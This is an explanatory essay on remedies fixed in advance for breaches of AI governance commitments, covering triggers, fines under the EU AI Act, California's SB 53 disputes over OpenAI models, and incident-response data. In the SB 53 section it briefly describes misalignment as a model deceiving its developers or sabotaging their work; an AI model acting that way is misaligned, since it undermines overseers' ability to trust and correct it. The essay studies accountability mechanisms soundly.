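# Remedies fixed in advance for breaches of AI governance commitments: graduated sanctions, proportionality and credibility

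## Remedies fixed before a breach: what they are and what they are for

A remedy fixed in advance is a consequence that a law, contract or public pledge sets for a breach before one occurs. Parking fines and late-payment charges are familiar examples. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), these remedies include fines on developers, orders to correct or withdraw a model, clauses that end a licence, and deposits that a company loses if it breaks a promise. Lawmakers and contract drafters have to decide what consequence should follow each kind of breach and how severe it should be. They also have to make it credible, since companies are unlikely to change what they do if they don't take the threat seriously.

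Remedies fixed in advance became a practical matter for the largest AI developers on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models (*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026, in the law-firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor). The Act uses this term for models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission can now demand documents, examine a model, require corrective measures and impose fines. Most of developers' voluntary commitments have no comparable enforcement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which rates the legitimacy of several AI governance arrangements, finds that the leading laboratories design their own commitments and revise them unilaterally, and that no external mechanism takes over if a laboratory's internal safety governance fails.

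### The basic terms

A commitment is a duty that an AI developer or deployer (an organisation that puts an AI system to use) has accepted by contract or public pledge, or that a legislature has imposed on it by law. A breach is a failure to perform that duty. A remedy is any response meant to deter, compensate for, correct or contain the breach, and a sanction is a remedy that imposes a burden on the party in breach. A fine is therefore both a remedy and a sanction, while a regulator's letter of advice after a minor breach is only a remedy. Not all writers on AI use "sanction" this way. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024), a review of 67 articles, uses "sanctions" for both punishment and redress to victims.

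In ordinary regulation, most responses to a breach are mild. *Regulatory Justice* (Macrory, 2006), a review of penalties for the UK government, found that the regulators it covered issued at least 400,000 warning letters and 145,000 statutory notices a year and brought at least 25,000 prosecutions.

A remedy is pre-declared if its kind and at least the limits of its size are on record before the breach. A remedy schedule matches kinds of breach to remedies. Macrory describes one from New South Wales, where workplace-safety law set fixed fines, from A$80 to A$1,200, for listed offences. The inspector decided whether to issue a fine but not its size, and an employer could have a court deal with the matter instead of paying.

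Such a list also needs a trigger, meaning the fact or finding that makes a remedy apply, and someone entitled to act on it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance that closely examines North Carolina's AI roadmap, advises drafters to name the statute, rule, budget line or contract clause that will enforce each recommendation, and to say who can invoke it. The roadmap already gives each of its 25 recommendations an owner and a date, so the study treats naming the enforcing instrument as a natural next step.

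An "if-then commitment" is a duty, not a remedy, despite its conditional form. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank: if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such commitments a key part of safety frameworks, the published rules by which developers assess and limit the severe risks of their models. In its example, a developer that finds its model can help novices create chemical, biological or nuclear weapons will tighten security, control deployment and monitor use in real time. The if-then form sets out these duties but leaves open what happens to a developer that finds the capability and does nothing.

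Karnofsky noted that regulators could enforce these commitments. Another weakness of a voluntary commitment is that the party bound by it can rewrite it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025, since updated) reports that in February 2026 the AI company Anthropic revised its framework and dropped a commitment to pause development if safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. A schedule of remedies would have been of little use there, because Anthropic revised the commitment rather than breaching it.

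A fictional case makes it easier to compare remedies. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion has promised that an outside evaluator will test each of its models before release. It skips the evaluation once and gains €90 million by releasing the model early.

### From automatic consequences to remedies chosen afterwards

Pre-declared remedies differ in how much they leave to someone's judgment after a breach. At one end of the range, the consequence is fully set in advance, as in NVIDIA's Open Model License. If a user disables or weakens a safety guardrail in the model without a substantially similar guardrail suited to the use, all the user's rights under the licence "will automatically terminate".

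The consequence in that clause is automatic, but somebody still has to judge whether a replacement guardrail is similar enough. The company's newer Open Model Agreement, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April, has no guardrail clause, but it ends a user's licence to a model on the date the user files certain patent or copyright suits over it. Filing a suit is hardly a breach, but it is a much clearer trigger because the filing date is on record. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on binding agreements between AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), suggests that where records can establish a failure, the contract could contain a trigger that a computer can decide and a routine that executes the remedy.

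The next type is a fixed tariff, which sets a stated amount for a stated breach, with little or no room to adjust it, as the New South Wales fines did. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes something close to this for AI agents that take on paid work. Before starting work, each agent would deposit computing resources, such as hours of processor time, and would forfeit them if it violated the contract. Both sides would therefore know the penalty in advance. The proposal leaves the detailed design to later work. Its alternative holds the agent's reward in escrow until someone verifies the work, and adds a penalty proportional to the severity of the violation, which leaves room for judgment.

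A cap on fines fixes only the most that an authority may demand. *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting the amount, the European Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, and any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. Before deciding, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider can therefore calculate its maximum fine from its own accounts, but not the amount it would actually pay.

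Some instruments list the kinds of remedy but not the amounts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let an executive council respond to a violation by requiring extra monitoring or restrictions, requiring a state to give up AI hardware, or calling for sanctions. States would know the possible remedies when they signed, but not which one a given violation would bring or how much hardware they might have to give up.

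At the opposite extreme from remedies fixed in advance, the remedy is chosen entirely after the breach. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) considers what a US court should do when a government agency has used AI unlawfully. The court might annul the agency's decisions, send them back for correction, issue an injunction against a specific fault in the system, or order structural changes such as external audits. The best choice depends on facts that nobody has beforehand. If an AI system has handled a very large number of benefit claims, annulling every decision may do more harm than good, and it may be wiser to send the decisions back but leave them in force in the meantime. If the system systematically denied benefits to eligible people, annulment may be necessary.

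### What a remedy is for

Macrory held that a sanction should aim to change the offender's behaviour, remove any financial gain from the breach, suit the particular offender, be proportionate, repair the harm where appropriate, and deter future breaches. For AI commitments, it helps to group these purposes a little differently, because they call for different remedies.

Deterrence aims to influence future decisions by the same developer or by others watching. To deter, a sanction has to make a breach not worth committing, so its size depends on what the developer stood to gain and how likely the breach was to be found and punished. In the fictional case, the starting point is the €90 million.

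Compensation is based instead on what other people lost, which may be unrelated to what the developer gained. If the unevaluated model turns out to be harmless, there is nobody to compensate and the developer keeps its gain, but if it does great damage, the losses could be many times the gain. The UK's Financial Services Authority pointed out to Macrory that some breaches cause no loss that can be attributed to an identifiable person, which is one reason the principle about restoring harm includes the words "where appropriate".

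Neither payment produces the missing evaluation or makes the model safer. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* makes this point about agreements to answer for a service failure, which allocate the consequences but do not replace evidence that the service respects its limits. To restore compliance, somebody has to order the developer to have the test done, and perhaps to change the internal process that allowed the release without it.

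Containing danger means restricting or withdrawing the model itself, and the developer's guilt matters less than the hazard. A fine under Article 101 requires a finding that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Requiring the same finding before withdrawal would leave a dangerous model on the market in the meantime, and permanently if the developer turned out to be blameless. Speed also matters more than it does for fines. The draft superintelligence treaty would give its council deadlines of hours and days, in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before taking protective action of their own.

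Records of past AI incidents include all these responses. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found punitive consequences in 114 incidents, or 10.75% of those it examined, including the dismissal of a German magazine editor who had published an AI-generated fake interview. AI companies paid compensation in 53 cases and led the removal of content or the recall of a product in 97. Many of these incidents involved no earlier commitment, so the counts indicate how varied the responses are but don't measure how well any of them works.

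The last purpose, showing that a promise is serious, differs from the others because a remedy can serve it even if no one ever breaches a commitment. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not use an AI advantage to overpower them, defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the promiser will uphold. Costly signals are one way to earn that belief. By the same reasoning, a developer that stakes a large sum on carrying out its own evaluations gives outsiders some reason to think it intends to do so, because a developer that planned to skip them would expect to lose the money.

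The useful size of the stake depends on whether a court would enforce it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) models contracts in which an AI provider promises to maintain a fallback capability and to pay a multiple of the actual loss if it fails. In the model, a court that recognises a legitimate interest behind the promise enforces the full multiple, and any other court reduces the payment to compensation, regardless of the contract's terms. The value of the promise as a signal therefore depends on how much of the payment the market expects courts to uphold. A sum chosen to impress outsiders will often exceed any loss, and a court might strike out the excess. One breach may call for several remedies. If a provider releases a model before completing a required evaluation, for example, the remedies could include an order to carry out the evaluation, a restriction on the model until the results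 are in, and a fine for the early release.

### The case for and against fixing remedies early

Fixing a remedy in advance tells the developer what will follow a breach and makes it harder for an authority to treat similar offenders differently. It can also save time. The UK's Environment Agency told Macrory that its cases took an average of seven months from the discovery of a breach to the start of proceedings, which is a long time in the life of an AI model. A fixed amount also leaves less to bargain over. *Negotiating EPA Penalties* describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency's penalty policies let officials adjust a penalty for the litigation risks they perceive, so a company with good lawyers may pay less for the same breach. An authority may also prefer a quiet settlement once the breach has happened, a problem economists call time inconsistency. The most encouraging figures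 come from Companies House, the UK company registry, which introduced set penalties for filing accounts late in 1992. The share of companies that complied rose immediately from 86% to 92%, and later to about 96%. These are the registry's own figures, with no comparison group, and few breaches are as easy to detect as a late filing.

But drafters cannot foresee every breach, and in a field that changes as quickly as AI the gaps are likely to be serious. A rigid schedule may contain no remedy for a new kind of failure, or may prescribe an absurd one. Fixed sums also go out of date. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency had to raise its maximum civil penalties for inflation in 2013. Companies may also come to treat fines as an ordinary business cost. A group of English trading-standards authorities warned Macrory that very profitable firms could build fixed penalties into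 their plans, and that companies in the premium-rate industry already wrote off fines of £100,000 as an expense.

The best-known evidence that people can treat a fine as a fee comes from day-care centres in Haifa. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) followed ten centres for 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six of them charged parents 10 shekels, under three dollars, for each child they collected more than ten minutes late. Late collections at those six rose from an average of 8 a week per centre before the fine to about 16 while it was in force, and stayed high after the centres dropped it in week 17. There was no such rise at the four centres without a fine. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up with records for individual families, found the same result, and the families who had already been late most often increased their lateness the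 most.

Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would presumably have stopped the lateness. Later survey experiments with an imagined day-care centre found that a fine reduced lateness, so the original effect may not be robust. Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is still relevant to anyone who writes a remedy schedule. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they came late too often, and some may have feared that the centre would turn their child away. The notice of the fine gave them reason to believe that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen. A developer could likewise conclude that the fine in a schedule is the worst it faces, unless the schedule makes clear that the authority can still restrict the model or order the missing evaluation after the developer has paid.

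## Writing a commitment so that a breach can be established

A remedy can follow only if somebody can prove the breach. The fictional developer promised that an outside evaluator would test each of its models before release. If accused of breaking that promise, it could reply that the product was an update and not a new model, that a university group had tried it for an afternoon, or that a preview for paying customers did not count as a release. The wording of the promise doesn't exclude any of these answers, and the developer named nobody to rule on them.

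A usable trigger has five parts. The first is a fact that people outside the company can observe. The second is a measurement rule that states which test establishes that fact, on which version of the model, and with what result. The third is a date, because without a deadline the company can never be late. The fourth is a finder of fact, the person or body whose ruling on what happened counts. The fifth is an amendment rule that states who may change the text, with how much notice, and whether a change covers work already under way.

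A small case from 2024 shows why dates and amendment rules matter. The first version of Anthropic's safety framework required the company to evaluate its models every three months. In a review of its own compliance, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It could measure the delay to the day because the policy specified an interval. In response, Anthropic clarified the definition of the interval and lengthened it to six months, arguing that rushing lowers the quality of testing.

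### Precise rules and broad standards

A precise rule settles most cases in advance, while a broad standard such as "adequate safeguards" leaves them to be judged later. Companies can get around both, but in different ways.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, adopted an unusually precise rule in August 2025. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. It thus avoided the rule by disputing its scope, and the number itself never came into question. Gallagher puts a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, at 49%. A score just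 under a limit may reflect a real improvement or training aimed at the test, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

Google's framework used a standard, calling for new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. Most people would call such a jump in performance material, but the standard contained no number and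 Google applied it itself.

There is still a reasonable case for standards. According to the log of past changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company gave up prespecified tests in 2024, arguing that they may miss emerging risks or prove too cautious. A drafter can combine the two forms by setting a number for ordinary cases and a standard for cases engineered to fall just below that number. But the standard is of little use if the company bound by it also decides what it means.

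### If-then commitments and the difficulty of measuring a capability

If-then commitments depend on a finding about what a model can do. In one of Karnofsky's examples in the Carnegie Endowment primer, the "if", or tripwire, is that the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer should then neither deploy nor keep the model unless it can reliably prevent users from getting such advice and terrorists from getting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

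The ideal test of the tripwire would give novices money, equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes or, more often, questions about chemistry and biology that are easier than the real task. A model that fails the easy questions is probably far from the tripwire, but a model that passes them may or may not have reached it. These tests are therefore better at showing that a developer has not breached its commitment than at showing that it has. The results also depend on the tester's skill, since a model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another. A high score may also come from memorised answers.

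Karnofsky noted that a commitment can leave a buffer by starting the duty when tests suggest the capability is near. A buffer also makes a breach easier to prove if the drafter defines "near" by a test score. An outsider can check whether a model scored above 60%, but can't directly check whether it could guide a novice through building a weapon.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found capability thresholds of this kind across the safety frameworks of twelve developers. Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard they are to apply. It is met if the company determines either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has dramatically accelerated. The second condition requires an observed or expected doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly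 due in large part to automated research. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In November Anthropic and an outside reviewer, METR, took different views of the capabilities of Anthropic's models. On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. Its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner (2026) observes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the two statements are compatible, because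 Anthropic based what it told investors on what it expected from future models. But the duty starts only when Anthropic makes its own determination, whatever METR concludes.

Leaving that finding to the company creates a conflict of interest. Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", in a passage that Gallagher quotes. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments. The pressure arose because an adverse finding could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. A heavier remedy makes an independent finder of fact more necessary, because it gives the company more reason to find in its own favour.

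### What companies say about their own breaches

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible noncompliance anonymously. The company promises to investigate each report and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it substantiates the report. It must tell its board about a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, and may tell the public. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The governance section sets no payment, pause or other specific consequence for a breach. A company officer makes the judgment calls on what the policy means.

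Some of Anthropic's goals are easier to check than its commitments. One goal in its safety roadmap, with a target date of 1 January 2027, was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. A written comparison had to show that the method matched or beat the outside participants in the company's bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed the goal in October 2026. However, Anthropic again judged the result itself, and its policy describes roadmap goals as "not hard commitments".

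OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. In the framework, the company promises to draft and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not adhered to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It makes no similar promise for California and specifies no sanction for a breach in either jurisdiction.

These companies can revise their texts freely, but they differ in how soon outsiders learn of a change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, and it issued five between February and July 2026. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates, and board-level bodies also oversee material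 ones. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of an update, so outsiders could be judging its conduct against an outdated text for up to a month.

Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its framework since May 2024 and says on its page for *The Frontier Safety Framework* that it will keep developing the text as it identifies new risks. Revision can strengthen a framework. For example, the April 2026 version added capability levels that trigger assessment and mitigation before a risk becomes critical, according to the summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Amendment causes the most trouble when a company can relax a duty just before it falls due.

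### California's duty to follow one's own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Developers still choose most of the framework's content, but the state can seek a fine if they don't follow it.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that because developers hold much of the expertise, the law trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. The evidence can then inform later laws. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. The law gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to prefer less detail, because the state could prove a breach of any specific sentence.

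Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already responded in this way. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for it, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. In its announcement, Anthropic says the framework describes how it assesses and mitigates risks from cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic states openly in its voluntary policy that separate documents will deal with regulatory requirements. Its most detailed promises are therefore in the voluntary policy, which it did not write for the law.

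### The allegations against OpenAI

The first public dispute over SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards against misalignment (a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work) and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Nolan (2026) set out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

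OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread its framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". In the model's safety report, it said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. California's Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

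One explicit sentence in the framework could have settled whether the safeguards depended on one condition or two. But even under OpenAI's reading, the duty depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure. OpenAI decided this itself, using substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The argument over misalignment safeguards resumed in July, when experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented those for large-scale internal use of its models, as Fortune (2026) reported.

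In September the Midas Project made the simpler allegation that OpenAI had not assigned the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra to any of the risk tiers, numbered one to three, in its new framework. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no mention of the tiers in the documentation for these models. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project objected that the older framework does not assess loss of control.

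Anyone can check whether the published documentation omits the tiers, but it is harder to say whether OpenAI had promised to include them. In its governance framework, OpenAI commits to reviewing the tiers for each category of risk when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, which supports the Midas Project's allegation. But it promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It defines none for harmful manipulation and calls most of those for loss of control exploratory. It also promises to publish details of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting", but does not specify that these will include a tier. The allegation looks strongest on loss of control, since OpenAI states that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm in that category. A sentence requiring OpenAI to publish a tier for every category on the day of release would have prevented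 most of the dispute.

### Pledges that name no consequence

Purely voluntary pledges can be harder still to test. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 54% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

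A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't establish a breach. A company may have protected its weights well and kept the details secret for security reasons, and only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting. Some companies on the list largely don't develop models. The wording also made breaches hard to establish. The companies promised, for example, to empower their trust and safety teams, but didn't specify what would count as doing so. The first seven signatories also limited their pledges to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, so a company that stayed behind the frontier might never have had to do anything.

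Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence is enough, fit each signatory's business, and allow public verification, perhaps through a report after six months. These changes would supply a rule for measuring compliance and a date for checking it. The 2023 commitments had no system for monitoring noncompliance and no penalty for it, so even a clearly proven breach would have had no prescribed consequence.

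### What a limited sample of tests can establish

A clear requirement may still be impossible to enforce well if the regulator sees only a sample of a model's outputs. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, worked out which requirements can deter every violator without driving out any compliant company. In their model, a company pays a fee *C* to enter the market and chooses a licence, which sets how much it can earn based on its test results. Violators should expect to earn no more than the fee under any licence, and every compliant company should have at least one licence under which it expects to earn more than the fee.

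Such a scheme exists only if every random mixture of violators is itself a violator. (The set of violators must also be "closed", a technical condition about borderline cases.) The reason is that expected earnings average out. Let *P* and *Q* be the patterns of test results from two models that break the rule, and let a company send a share *λ* of its users to the first and the rest to the second. Under any licence *π*, its expected earnings are

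*λ* E<sub>P</sub>[*π*] + (1 − *λ*) E<sub>Q</sub>[*π*].

If neither model can earn more than *C*, the mixture cannot either. A mixture that satisfies the rule would therefore be a compliant product that no licence makes profitable. If the regulator adds a more generous licence to make the mixture profitable, at least one of the two violating models can profit from that licence too.

Checklists often let a company pass by mixing behaviours that would each fail on their own. Suppose a rule requires an error rate below 10% for each of two groups of users. Model A has error rates of 4% and 14%, and model B has 14% and 4%, so both fail. A company that sends each user to one of them at random has an error rate of 9% for both groups and passes. Singh and colleagues simulated a similar case with three forbidden patterns of results. A regulator that compared the company's results with each pattern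 separately licensed an equal mixture of all three, while one that also tested against mixtures did not.

The regulator has two options, each with a drawback. It can treat every mixture of violators as a violation, which will exclude some compliant companies, or it can replace the checklist with a single measure, such as the average error across both groups. A limit on an average can satisfy the condition, but models A and B both average 9% and would pass a 10% limit even though each serves one group badly. The result also assumes that companies know how good their models are and respond to expected profit. Singh and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to contracts whose penalties depend on test results.

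### Rewriting the fictional promise

The fictional developer promised to have a procedure carried out, so proving a breach needs records and no statistical inference about the model. A version that somebody could enforce might read:

> From 1 January 2027, the developer will not give any customer access to a covered model, including preview access, until the named evaluator has published a certificate for it. The certificate must confirm that the evaluator ran version 3 of the published test protocol on the model, in the configuration that customers will use, with at least 20 working days of access. A covered model is any model, whatever its purpose, whose weights or computing budget per answer differ from those of every model that already has a certificate. The evaluator may give a written exemption for a minor change. If the developer disputes a breach, the named arbitrator will decide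 within 15 working days. The developer may amend this commitment on 90 days' public notice, but no amendment applies to a model whose training began before the notice.

If the developer opens access on 1 March and the evaluator has published neither a certificate nor an exemption, those facts establish the breach. Nobody has to show that the model was dangerous or that the developer intended to break the commitment. The phrase "whatever its purpose" rules out xAI's defence of its coding model, and the reference to computing budget covers an upgrade that lets an existing model use more computation for each answer. The last sentence prevents the developer from withdrawing the commitment while a finished model awaits testing.

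The new text has drawbacks. Twenty working days is a long delay for a company that updates its models every few weeks, and the exemption for minor changes reintroduces a broad standard, though the evaluator now applies it. An evaluator that depends on the developer for income may be too generous with both certificates and exemptions. The certificate also confirms only that the test took place, so the developer could receive alarming results and release the model the next day without breaching this commitment. A duty to act on the results would need its own trigger, with a stated score.

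## Choosing the kind of remedy

The certificate clause makes a skipped evaluation easy to prove but attaches no consequence to it. The drafter still has to choose a remedy that suits the purpose, and to consider that some remedies also hurt people who had no part in the breach, such as customers who built products on the model.

### What has followed AI incidents so far

The 2025 study *What Comes After Harm?* counted the responses to 1,060 AI incidents. The researchers used every complete entry submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a public collection that draws mainly on news reports. They studied 200 incidents that had led to some substantial action, sorted the responses into ten kinds, and had the language model GPT-4 Turbo look for those kinds in the full set. An incident could involve several of them. Eight of the ten bear on the choice of remedy:

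| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% |
| Legal action begun | 176 | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11.4% |
| Punitive consequence | 114 | 10.75% |
| Change to the AI system's design | 112 | 10.6% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% |
| Lasting shutdown of a product or feature | 47 | 4.4% |

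Regulators and other government bodies imposed punitive consequences in 101 of the 114 incidents. The companies themselves initiated 109 of the 112 design changes and 39 of the 47 shutdowns. A remedy schedule could give some of those decisions to someone other than the companies.

The smaller counts are rough. The researchers checked GPT-4 Turbo against human coders on 200 incidents and found that it identified the type of response correctly 87% of the time. Errors at that rate could considerably distort the count for a rare response. News reports also miss private settlements and quiet repairs. Still, such errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 541 public statements and 65 cases of compensation.

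### Public findings and corrective orders

The mildest remedy is a public finding that a company broke its commitment. A regulator, a court or an outside auditor can issue one. It deters breaches by threatening the company's reputation, and it gives customers and victims facts they can act on. It harms few outsiders, but it may change little. *What Comes After Harm?* gives the example of an analytics system that the consulting firm McKinsey supplied to the Rikers Island jail in New York. The system stayed in use after the news organisation ProPublica exposed its links to violence.

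Companies may take published findings more seriously when the body that publishes them can also impose fines. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives the example of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The European Commission's early proceedings against X, TikTok, Meta and others produced no fines in the first year. Christoph believes platforms still took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission demanding information and publishing preliminary findings, but the article has no figures to support this.

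A corrective order requires the company to do what it should have done already, or to change the process that failed. Regulators and courts can issue one, and the company in breach bears most of the cost. However, the company may not obey. In 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to make sure its suppliers protected personal data. According to the FTC, Rite Aid then carried out many of its security checks on suppliers orally and had no documents to back them up. The agency's next order, in 2023, required outside assessments of the company's information security and a yearly certificate of compliance from its chief executive.

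### Restricting or withdrawing a model under Article 93

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request measures from the provider of a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 of the Act. It can ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk at EU level if an official evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. Systemic risks include harm to democratic processes and to public or economic security (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Finally, the Commission can ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

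These powers are stronger than the word "request" suggests, because the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply. The Commission can make a request without finding the provider at fault, though it needs such a finding to impose a fine.

The power to demand compliance oddly covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the special duties for models with systemic risk, including evaluation. Suppose the fictional developer's skipped evaluation also breached Article 55. The Commission could fine the developer, or evaluate the model itself and request safeguards if the results were worrying. It could perhaps restrict the model, since Article 93 sets no further condition for doing so. It is less clear that the Commission could use Article 93 simply to tell the developer to run the missing evaluation.

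Before requesting a measure, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can resolve an investigation without a formal finding of infringement. Such a deal may make the model safer sooner, but it leaves customers and victims without a public finding of infringement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets out the procedure, allows the Commission to reopen closed proceedings if the provider breaks its binding commitments or supplied misleading information.

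Withdrawing a model contains danger better than any other remedy here, provided the company still controls the model. If it has published the weights, other people's copies will stay in use. Withdrawal is also the remedy most likely to hurt bystanders. The European Commission accepts complaints about a model's provider from businesses that have built AI systems on the model. These businesses may be the first outsiders to notice a breach, but a successful complaint could leave them without the model their own product depends on. A narrower restriction, such as disabling one dangerous function or barring new customers, would spare some of them. When there is no immediate danger, the authority could also give existing customers time to switch.

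### One-off and daily fines

A one-off fine punishes a breach that has already happened. A daily fine, which EU law calls a periodic penalty payment, pushes a company to end an ongoing breach, because the amount owed grows until the company complies. It therefore suits a missing document, which the company can still supply, better than a false statement it has already made. Regulators and courts can impose either kind if a law gives them the power. Shareholders bear much of the cost, and customers may bear some of it through higher prices.

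It is unclear whether the European Commission can impose daily fines on providers of general-purpose models. The opening sentence of Article 101, in the Commission's consolidated text, lets it impose fines. A later sentence refers to "fixing the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", but nothing in the Article creates such a payment or limits its size.

The closest thing to an official interpretation is the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, which repeats the inconsistency. The recitals on penalties and the basic five-year time limit mention only fines. The rules on interrupting and suspending that limit refer to "fines or periodic penalty payments", but don't identify the source of any power to impose periodic payments. When the Commission explained which enforcement powers would apply from August, it listed fines but not periodic penalty payments.

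EU legislators were much clearer about AI systems, the products that companies build on models. *Article 75c*, which an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus added to the Act in July 2026, expressly provides for daily payments. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, can use them to make a company do any of seven things, including submitting to an inspection, answering an information request, taking corrective action and keeping a binding commitment. Each day's payment can be up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. For the fictional developer, which has an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, so total payments at that rate would exceed its €90 million gain on the 33rd day.

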